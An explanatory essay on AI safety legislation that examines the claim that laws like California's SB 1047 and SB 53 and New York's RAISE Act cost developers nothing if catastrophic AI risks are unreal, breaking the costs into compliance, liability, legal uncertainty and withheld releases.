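# The argument that AI safety laws cost nothing if the risks are not real

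## The bills and the charge that they regulate science fiction

The no-cost argument, made in American debates over AI regulation, holds that if catastrophic AI risks are not real, a law aimed only at those risks burdens no developer. Supporters of state safety bills have used it against critics who call the risks speculative. They reason that a company whose model could never help anyone build a weapon has nothing to fear from a law about models that could. The dispute centers on California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The argument also bears on two later laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

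All three concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Developers train such a model by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the program's outputs. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Legislators have used compute as a rough stand-in for capability, and the usual compute threshold, above which a law applies, is 10^26 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to perform that many.

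Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access through an app or a website. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. A model released this way is an open-weight model, and a version that someone else makes by training it further is a derivative model. Developers cannot recall published weights, which is one reason open-weight developers took a particular interest in SB 1047.

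### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a summary for an April hearing, the early text required safeguards from companies that supplied computing power for training as well as from model developers. Early versions also contained a limited duty exemption, which released a developer from most duties if it could show that its model lacked hazardous capabilities.

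LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions of the bill dated June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. Among other changes, the amendments replaced a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" against disaster with the negligence standard of reasonable care, which means taking the precautions a sensible person would take. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate on August 29 by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting among other things that it sorted models by size and cost.

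The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models above both a compute and a cost threshold. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, guard the weights against theft and build in a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, the bill's term for mass-casualty or very costly damage, and take reasonable care to prevent one. Developers also had to undergo an annual audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours, duties also listed in the summary in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum civil penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of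 computing power, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

Wiener returned the following year with a milder bill. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's alert, described it as the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation and SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 imposes no general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its main requirements: developers must publish a safety framework on their websites, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others,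 send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework and the risk assessments are required only of the largest developers. The statute also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's law became much like California's only after it was amended. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment that gave the act its final text on March 27, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, lawmakers cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with California's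 revenue test of $500 million a year.

The final act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers of frontier models to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. According to Davis Polk (2026), the heaviest obligations fall on large developers, who must also follow the frameworks they publish. A client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that some provisions still depart markedly from California's law and that a new office within the New York Department of Financial Services will have authority to write rules.

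| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | RAISE Act, final text (in force from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations at a cost over $100 million, or costly further training of such a model | Training above 10^26 operations; fullest duties for developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Two tiers, with the same revenue test as SB 53 |
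| Harm | "Critical harm": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes by a model acting largely on its own; harms of comparable gravity | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or loss of control | Closely aligned with SB 53 |
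| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, testing, reasonable care, annual audit, incident reports | Public safety framework, report on each new model, risk assessments to the state, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Public safety framework, disclosures to the state, incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

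Most of the entries under "main duties" apply whether or not anything goes wrong. SB 1047 combined these duties with heavier liability after harm, while the later laws consist almost entirely of disclosure and reporting requirements.

### The charge

Critics of SB 1047 said the disasters it was meant to prevent, such as bioweapons and attacks on power grids, were imaginary or too remote to justify regulation. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee when she wrote to Wiener in August 2024. She complained that the bill leaned heavily toward "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms already visible, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, also dismissed the bill's targets as "hypothetical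 risks". He wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI, not the general-purpose technology itself. The Economist called fear of AI catastrophe "quasi-religious".

"Hypothetical" can mean several things here, and the critics did not always separate them. It can mean that the event has not happened yet. In 2024 that was true of a mass-casualty attack made possible by a frontier model, but it is true of every kind of accident before the first one. It can also mean that the probability is too small to justify a law. Lofgren's letter added that addressing distant dangers takes time away from present ones, an objection that could hold even if the distant dangers were real. The no-cost argument requires the probability to be zero, so a critic who thinks the risk is small but real has not granted its premise.

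Wiener replied that the bill concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that he called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made.

The text of the bill supports Wiener in this exchange. An existential risk, in the usual sense, is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, and nothing in SB 1047 required a threat on that scale. A cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage would have qualified. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion in damage worldwide by the US government's estimate, with no frontier model involved. But critics could accept that cyberattacks and pathogens are real and still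 doubt that a language model would add much to what a capable attacker can already do. The model's contribution was still hypothetical in 2024, and listing familiar disasters does not settle how large it would be.

When California's legislators passed SB 53, they treated catastrophic risk as a possibility, not a certainty. The statute's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, refer to advances in capability that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". Another finding states that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." A developer below today's thresholds could read that sentence as notice that the thresholds may change.

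### Federal law and the state statutes in December 2026

Congress can override state law by statute, which lawyers call preemption, but it has passed nothing that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The main federal attempts of the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

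Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has objected throughout that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. No court resolved the question in Colorado's case, because the state replaced its act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any ruling on the lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's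 company xAI.

The frontier laws face a more direct challenge in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), however, wrote in a Q&A that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a frontier safety bill from Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the Illinois bill had passed only weeks before.

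Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. They had narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk matters that the bill itself regulates. According to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the June draft. The narrower preemption would still cover the frontier laws. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois measure as the kind of statute the clause targets.

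A developer that regards the risks as fiction would gain little from the exchange. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and defines catastrophe similarly, as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework, much as in California. They would also undergo an annual compliance audit, which SB 53 does not require. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to retain a federally licensed outside assessor with continuing access to their unredacted records. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with California's cap of $1 million per violation. The secretary of commerce could also suspend work on a model after finding that it presented an imminent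 catastrophic risk.

Trahan has since moved toward giving states more freedom to regulate. On November 19 she published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. How much of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would survive depends on who decides which law is more protective, and on whether they compare the statutes whole or clause by clause. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a competing plan the same day from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, the same month the RAISE Act takes effect.

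## The argument, who made it and what it assumes

Nathan Calvin stated the no-cost argument outright on August 19, 2024, nine days before the California Assembly passed SB 1047. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, which in California means helping a legislator draft a bill and then campaigning for it. Luisa Rodriguez was interviewing him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and they had been discussing whether the makers of AI models should answer for what other people do with them. Calvin said that one thing he liked about liability was that "if the risks do not manifest, then the companies aren't liable." A developer that tests for the dangers, doesn't find them and releases a model that harms nobody is "good," he said.

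He offered this as a reason why people who disagree about AI could support the same bill. He thought nobody could be very confident about whether or when the dangers would arrive. Some people had worried about GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, and in his view it had turned out not to pose those dangers. So he wanted a policy that would make sense whether or not the dangers were real, and he contrasted liability with measures like shutting down AI development, which would be very costly even if the danger was imaginary. He said that someone who thought the risk from the next few models was low could still back SB 1047.

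Rodriguez objected that it was "kind of dismissive" to say the bill had no costs if the risks weren't real, since it had financial costs and might also change companies' incentives. Calvin replied that testing and compliance would cost little compared with training a frontier model. As evidence that companies could manage it, he pointed to the GPT-4 system card, the document in which OpenAI described its safety testing. He also compared the bill to house insurance, which people buy even though their house is not certain to burn down.

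Within about a minute, Calvin had gone from "no cost" to "small cost". This was a small retreat, because earlier in the same interview he had estimated the cost of compliance at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, which is at least $1 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold. Even his original statement had the developer testing for the dangers, which costs money, so his claim of no cost applied only to the liability.

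The insurance comparison, though, gives up the original claim. A homeowner pays the premium every year, including all the years in which the house doesn't burn, and a homeowner who knew that the house could not burn would be wasting the money. Calvin was now supposing "a few percent risk of a really bad outcome." Take 3%, and a disaster that does $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $15 million, and spending $1 million on precautions makes sense if they remove more than a fifteenth of the danger. That may well be right, but it is an argument for people who think the risk might be real, and the skeptic whom the no-cost argument was supposed to win over doesn't think so. (The comparison is also off in another way. Homeowners insure their own houses, while an AI developer would be paying mostly to protect other people.)

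### What Wiener, Bores and others said

Senator Wiener makes the argument as a complaint about his opponents. When Kelsey Piper interviewed him for Vox's newsletter in July 2024, she mentioned critics who compared the bill to holding engine makers liable for car accidents. Wiener answered that engine makers are already liable if their negligence contributed to the crash, and that AI developers already face lawsuits under ordinary negligence law. He added, "We definitely hear contradictions." He said some opponents told him that the dangers were "all science fiction" and the models' capabilities very limited, and then said, "We can't possibly be liable if these catastrophes happen."

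That charge of inconsistency doesn't include the claim that the bill is free. When Wiener did talk about cost, he said it was small. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the transcript of a June hearing, he told legislators that the attorney general could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. He added that the bill would not impede innovation "in any way." This comes close to Calvin's argument, but Wiener thought the risks were real and did not make his argument depend on their being unreal. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Lofgren, he answered the science fiction charge by calling the risks "very tangible" and the duties "modest and straightforward." He made the same case on a podcast, *State Senator Scott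 Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), where he said he was "not a doomer" and pointed out that criminals already try to shut down power grids.

Wiener defended SB 53 in much the same way a year later. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asking how legislators could know they would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that the bill was "very light touch" and concerned transparency. No legislator at that hearing argued that the bill would cost nothing if the risks were imaginary.

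Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, came nearer to the no-cost argument in *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that the bill might discourage Meta from publishing its models' weights. Bores said he didn't think it was "going to change behavior." The bill defined critical harm as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. As far as he could tell, no product on the market reached that level, and he hoped that any company's board would want to stay below it with or without a law. He acknowledged that developers would have to do "some work upfront writing things down on paper." So he was claiming that the burden would be small because companies would behave this way anyway, which is a different reason from Calvin's.

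An essay in Lawfare defended SB 1047 and the RAISE Act on similar grounds. It argued that both let companies choose their own safety measures, do not let private parties sue, and cap penalties at a level unlikely to ruin a company. It conceded that each of these choices involves trade-offs.

A few skeptics also reached a version of the argument. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported SB 1047, collected reactions to the bill, including one from Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur. Knoop had opposed the bill but then decided that it was a "no op," a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. He thought it might reassure worried people and prevent something worse, but he would have opposed it again if it had done anything.

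In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) wrote that it is "very hard to simultaneously argue" that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution and that there is no risk of it enabling a catastrophe. Wiener had asked how people could fear liability for an event they considered impossible, while Lovely questioned how they could consider it impossible given their other claims about AI.

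### The premises

Calvin was speaking off the cuff, and nobody should expect a podcast answer to be a proof. To get from what he said to the conclusion that a law burdens no developer if the risks are unreal, one needs something like this:

1. A developer owes penalties or damages only after a catastrophe of the kind the law describes.
2. If the risks are not real, no model will cause or enable such a catastrophe.
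3. Nobody will successfully blame a developer for a catastrophe that its model did not help to bring about.
4. The duties that apply before any harm, such as testing and publishing a safety plan, cost nothing worth counting.
5. Developers, their investors and their lawyers are sure enough of all this that they don't spend money or hold back models as a precaution.

The claim that no catastrophe will occur is true by definition if the risks are not real. The other claims are about law and business, and each could be false even if AI is harmless.

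Wiener told the June hearing that under SB 1047 developers would owe nothing until a disaster happened. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked him that summer to drop what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement." According to Lovely, Anthropic wanted developers to write their own safety plans, and to share liability only if a catastrophe happened and shortcomings in the plan had materially contributed to it. The no-cost argument fits that proposal better than it fits the bill Anthropic was objecting to. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the legislature had adopted a good fraction of what Anthropic asked for, so the bill had moved some way toward the proposal by the time he made the argument. Under SB 53, however, a large developer that fails to publish its safety framework can owe up to $1 million even if nothing goes wrong that year.

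The claim about misplaced blame is easy to overlook. Even if AI models can't help anyone attack a power grid, people will still attack power grids, and some of the attackers will have used a chatbot. A developer could be certain that its model contributed nothing and still expect to spend years in court proving it. The drafters tried to limit this. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that under his bill a model had to make a material difference, so a developer would not be held responsible for a general overview of bomb-making that anyone could find with a search engine. But lawyers can still argue, at length and at the developer's expense, about whether a particular answer made a material difference.

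Supporters defended the duties that apply before any harm occurs by saying that the companies were already carrying them out. Wiener said repeatedly at the June hearing that the big developers had promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to perform safety evaluations, and that the bill required them to do what they had promised. If so, the law adds little to their costs, whether or not the risks are real. That makes this a separate argument from Calvin's, and the two don't combine very well. Companies test for dangerous capabilities because they think their models might have them. A developer convinced that the dangers are fiction has the least reason to test voluntarily, so the required tests are a new expense for that developer. The reply "you already do this" is therefore weakest for the skeptics to whom the no-cost argument is addressed.

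SB 1047 once had a limited duty exemption that would have made the argument stronger. Under it, a harmless model would have escaped many of the bill's costs, though not the cost of showing that it was harmless. At the June hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's amendment removing the exemption. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz blamed the bill's opponents for the loss of a provision that could only have narrowed the bill.

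The remaining issue is confidence, because even if a model is harmless, its developer, insurers and investors have to decide what to do before anyone knows this for certain. Labenz raised this difficulty with Bores. A pandemic can kill ten million people, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one means 100 expected deaths, and nobody understands these models well enough to vouch for odds like that. In response to this sort of worry, Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that developers would not have to prove a negative. They would have to evaluate their models reasonably and take reasonable steps against any real danger they found. This is a good answer to the complaint that compliance would be impossible, but it is less useful to a cautious general counsel who wants to know today what a court will consider reasonable in five years.

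### Four kinds of cost

It helps to write the costs down separately. The burden that a safety law places on one developer is roughly

F + p·q·L + U + R

F is the fixed cost of the duties that apply before any harm: testing, writing and publishing plans, audits, and reports. The product pqL is the expected cost of liability after harm, where p is the probability that the developer's model causes or enables a disaster covered by the law, q is the probability that a court then finds the developer at fault, and L is what the developer would have to pay. U is the cost of legal uncertainty, such as paying lawyers to work out what "reasonable care" requires and delaying a release while they do. R is the value of the releases the developer gives up, such as an open-weight model whose weights it decides to keep private.

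If the risks are not real, p is zero and so is the middle term, but the other three terms need not be.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A developer spends $100 million training a model. The chance of a covered disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, a court would find the developer at fault half the time, and the developer would then owe $500 million. The expected liability is 0.0001 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $25,000 a year. If testing and paperwork come to 1% of the training cost, F is $1 million, forty times as much. If the skeptic is right and p is zero, the developer saves the $25,000 but still pays the $1 million, plus U and R.

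One percent is at the low end of what supporters expected. Chris Painter, policy director of the testing organization METR, also told the June hearing that testing would cost a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. Will Rinehart complained in AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that advocates of such laws "tend to downplay compliance costs."

The other numbers are less certain. For expected liability to equal $1 million of fixed costs, the chance of disaster would have to be 1 in 250 a year, or the damages would have to reach $20 billion. Damages that large are not absurd, since the NotPetya malware did about half that much. But the $500 million in the example assumes that the developer pays for the whole disaster. SB 1047's civil penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million for this model, which lowers the expected cost to $500.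 So the no-cost argument removes an expected cost that could be large for a developer worried about an enormous disaster, but is small for the skeptics it is meant to reassure, who already think disaster very unlikely.

Some of that liability would exist without the law. At the June hearing, Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked Wiener whether SB 1047 would stop other lawsuits. Wiener said that it would not, and that people could already sue developers under ordinary negligence law and would still be able to. He meant this as a point in the bill's favor, since it created much narrower liability than developers already faced. As far as liability goes, it is a point in the bill's favor, because a developer that might owe $500 million to the victims of a disaster under existing law doesn't start owing it because of SB 1047. But if the bill adds less to the middle term than in the example, the fixed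 costs are an even larger share of what it adds.

Under SB 53, the middle term nearly disappears for every developer. The law has no general duty of reasonable care, and its penalties are for breaking its own rules on publishing, reporting and following a safety framework. A compliant developer's cost is almost entirely F, which is the same whether the developer worries about engineered pandemics or dismisses the whole subject. That leaves hardly any liability for the no-cost argument to remove. Wiener's description of the law as "light touch" is a better defense of it, because it is a claim about the size of F.

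U and R are harder to quantify, and they are partly related to p. If models stayed harmless for twenty years and no developer ever lost a case, lawyers would worry less and companies would release things they had once held back. In that sense, Calvin's argument becomes more accurate over time. But p can be zero from the first day without anyone knowing it, and lawyers respond to the probability they perceive.

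Calvin acknowledged the problem with R. He told 80,000 Hours that there were good-faith objections about how the bill might change the behavior of companies whose models startups build on. He thought the damage would be confined to "a pretty narrow circumstance": a developer spends over $100 million on a model, finds in testing that it could cause a catastrophe, and has no way to publish the weights safely. This is the no-cost argument applied to open-weight models. If the dangers aren't real, the tests don't find any, and the developer publishes the weights. The argument works provided that developers withhold only the models that fail their tests. A month earlier, Piper had raised with Wiener the worry that fear of liability might make companies "way too conservative." Wiener replied by listing the amendments he had made for open-weight developers. Those amendments were a reason to think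 the fear excessive, but they did not show that no company would act on it.

### Whether the critics contradict themselves

Wiener heard opponents say both that the catastrophes were fiction and that they couldn't possibly accept liability for them. These statements contradict each other only if people who don't expect a catastrophe have no reason to object to a law that makes them liable for one. But F, U and R, the three terms that remain when p is zero, are all reasons to object.

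Lofgren's letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, shows how one person can hold both positions. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. She also objected that the bill based liability on guidance that did not yet exist, because nobody had developed the standardized evaluations a developer would need to tell whether its model could cause a critical harm. Wiener disputed both points, but they are compatible. If the science is too immature to identify a dangerous model, it is also too immature to clear a safe one, so the developer of a safe model has reason to object.

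An opposition witness at the June hearing gave a more everyday example. The witness, from a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego, said that an arsonist could use the forecasts it sold for preventing forest fires to find the driest day, and "I am liable for that." This worry doesn't depend on believing that AI is about to become dangerous. The witness was probably wrong about the law. The company's model was too small for the bill to cover, as the witness admitted, and Wiener pointed out that opponents kept talking as if he had proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it acted reasonably, though he had rejected that. Still, fearing a bill because you misread it isn't the same as holding two beliefs that can't both be true.

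Wiener said that "some people" called the risks fiction, and then that "they" refused liability, but these may have been two different groups. Members of a coalition can disagree with each other without any of them being inconsistent. According to Calvin, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who called the risks science fiction. The lobbyists in Sacramento mostly did not say that. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the June hearing, said nobody had told her directly that they objected to how the bill defined critical harm. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that day to liability for "downstream misuse," severe penalties and unworkable requirements. When OpenAI came out against the bill in August, it said that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government, which suggests that it did not consider them imaginary.

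Calvin himself suggested another reason why someone might deny the risk and still fight the bill. He thought much of the opposition had little to do with the details of SB 1047 and came from a worry that if opponents conceded anything, other states would follow and later laws would go further. The formula leaves out this cost because it comes from laws that nobody has written yet. It should matter more to people who think the risks are fictional, because they expect all of those later laws to be mistakes too.

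The charge of contradiction does succeed against a narrower target, the opponent who holds that models cannot cause catastrophes, that courts would never wrongly blame a developer for one, that the meaning of "reasonable care" is clear enough, and that the liability provisions would nevertheless be ruinous. The first three beliefs imply that developers face no expected liability and no costly uncertainty. A skeptic who objects to the liability provisions therefore has to object to the courts or the drafting. It is useful to get skeptics to say which, because a legislator can address bad drafting but can't do much about a general feeling that the whole idea is absurd.

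A commenter on Mowshowitz's post tried to work out what an opponent of SB 1047 must logically believe. The answer was some combination of that there are no near-term catastrophic risks significant enough to warrant this level of regulation, that companies shouldn't be liable for such risks even if they exist, that better alternatives are available, or that the bill would be ineffective or counterproductive. The list is useful and covers most of the opposition. But whether a risk is significant enough to "warrant this level of regulation" depends on the cost of the regulation as well as the size of the risk. Someone who thinks there is no risk only has to think the bill has some cost to oppose it, and Calvin conceded that it does.

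Lovely's charge needs a different test, because it concerns denial of the risk, not fear of lawsuits. A technology can transform the economy without enabling massacres. A skeptic might say that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work, or that AI will help defenders more than attackers. But the abilities behind the benefits and the harms overlap, which supports Lovely. Wiener told the June hearing about a model that had come up with new antibiotics, and it would be strange if models became expert at designing molecules that kill bacteria but stayed useless for designing ones that kill people. So anyone who predicts the benefits and rules out the harms owes an explanation of why the harms would not come too, though some people can give one. Lovely was describing people who say there is no risk, and only they owe this explanation, not someone who expects both an industrial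 revolution and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in August 2024 that prominent people in the industry were dismissing the dangers as science fiction in their fight against SB 1047, and that many of them had earlier raised safety concerns themselves. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have found the new opinion convenient. It is fair to hold the reversal against them when they ask the public to trust their judgment about risk, but it doesn't change F, which they would have to pay whatever they really believed.

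## Which models and which harms trigger the duties

The fixed cost F falls only on the developers a law covers. Legislators have used two kinds of threshold to set a law's scope. A size threshold, measured in training compute, training cost or company revenue, determines which developers must write safety plans, run tests and file reports. A harm threshold, measured in deaths, injuries or dollars of damage, determines which disasters those plans and tests must address. Developers above the size threshold must meet these duties whether or not their models are dangerous. Small developers therefore avoid F, but a large developer bears all of it even if its model is harmless.

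### Compute, training cost and revenue

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. In its written analysis for the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked specifications that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, but warned that they might not be reliable. A model trained on that many tokens would need about 1.3 trillion parameters to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The committee thought the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that compute, so as far as legislators knew when they were debating SB 1047, it would not have covered any existing model.

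The earliest versions of the bill had no dollar test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2024 text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. By April 30 the text compared performance with that of a model trained on that much compute "in 2024." This would have frozen the standard at a 2024 level of performance while engineers kept finding ways to reach it with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a developer in 2029 could match a 2024 model of 10^26 operations with about 3 × 10^24, a thirty-second as much, and the bill would still have covered the new model.

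In a May 8 letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a coalition of industry groups complained that nobody could tell which models would meet the performance test and that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. On June 5 Wiener replaced the performance test with a cost test. The amended text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

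Later amendments dealt with fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. From June 20, the bill treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model and made whoever fine-tuned it responsible for it. In August legislators added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, so the $10 million test would have made no difference until the price of compute fell by about two-thirds.

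SB 1047 also had a size test for companies that might never train a model themselves. The final text, in AGORA's copy, defined a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, companies renting out very large amounts of compute would have had to verify their customers' identities. This applied to every such customer, regardless of what the customer's model could do.

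SB 53 originally used only compute to decide which developers it covered. In July 2025 it added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained as a way to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, but the committee's September analysis also describes a new lower tier. Developers that pass 10^26 operations with less revenue have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The September changes reduced the duties of a company with $300 million in revenue but added a few for one with $50 million, which July's revenue test would have exempted.

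The RAISE Act's size test changed too. New York's legislature passed a version in June 2025 aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceeded a compute threshold, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Amendments agreed with Governor Hochul then made the act's scope nearly the same as SB 53's. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck found two differences. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities to the extent that they do academic research.

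| Text | Size test | Harm the duties concern |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Mass casualties from weapons; $500 million from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from autonomous crime |
| SB 1047, June 5, 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Largely the same |
| SB 1047, June 20, 2024 | The same, plus fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations | Mass casualties now count for cyberattacks and autonomous crime too |
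| SB 1047, final | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | The same, if the model caused or "materially enabled" the harm |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over $100 million in training cost, or a compute test | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in revenue | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
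| SB 53, final | Over 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, final | As in SB 53, with the two differences Gluck found | As in SB 53 |

### Why size is a poor stand-in for danger

SB 53 bases a developer's duties on its revenue and the amount of computation used to train its models, whether or not those models turn out to be dangerous. Suppose two developers each have $600 million in revenue and train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One model turns out to be good at designing pathogens and the other is useless for it. Both developers have to publish a safety framework, report on the new model and send risk assessments to the state. If the developer of the harmless model had $400 million in revenue instead, most of its duties would disappear.

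Legislators used training compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Larger models also tend to be more capable, and legislators were worried about capable models. Similarly, a city inspects sound elevators along with faulty ones to find out which are which. People who defend those inspections don't claim they are free for the owners of sound elevators.

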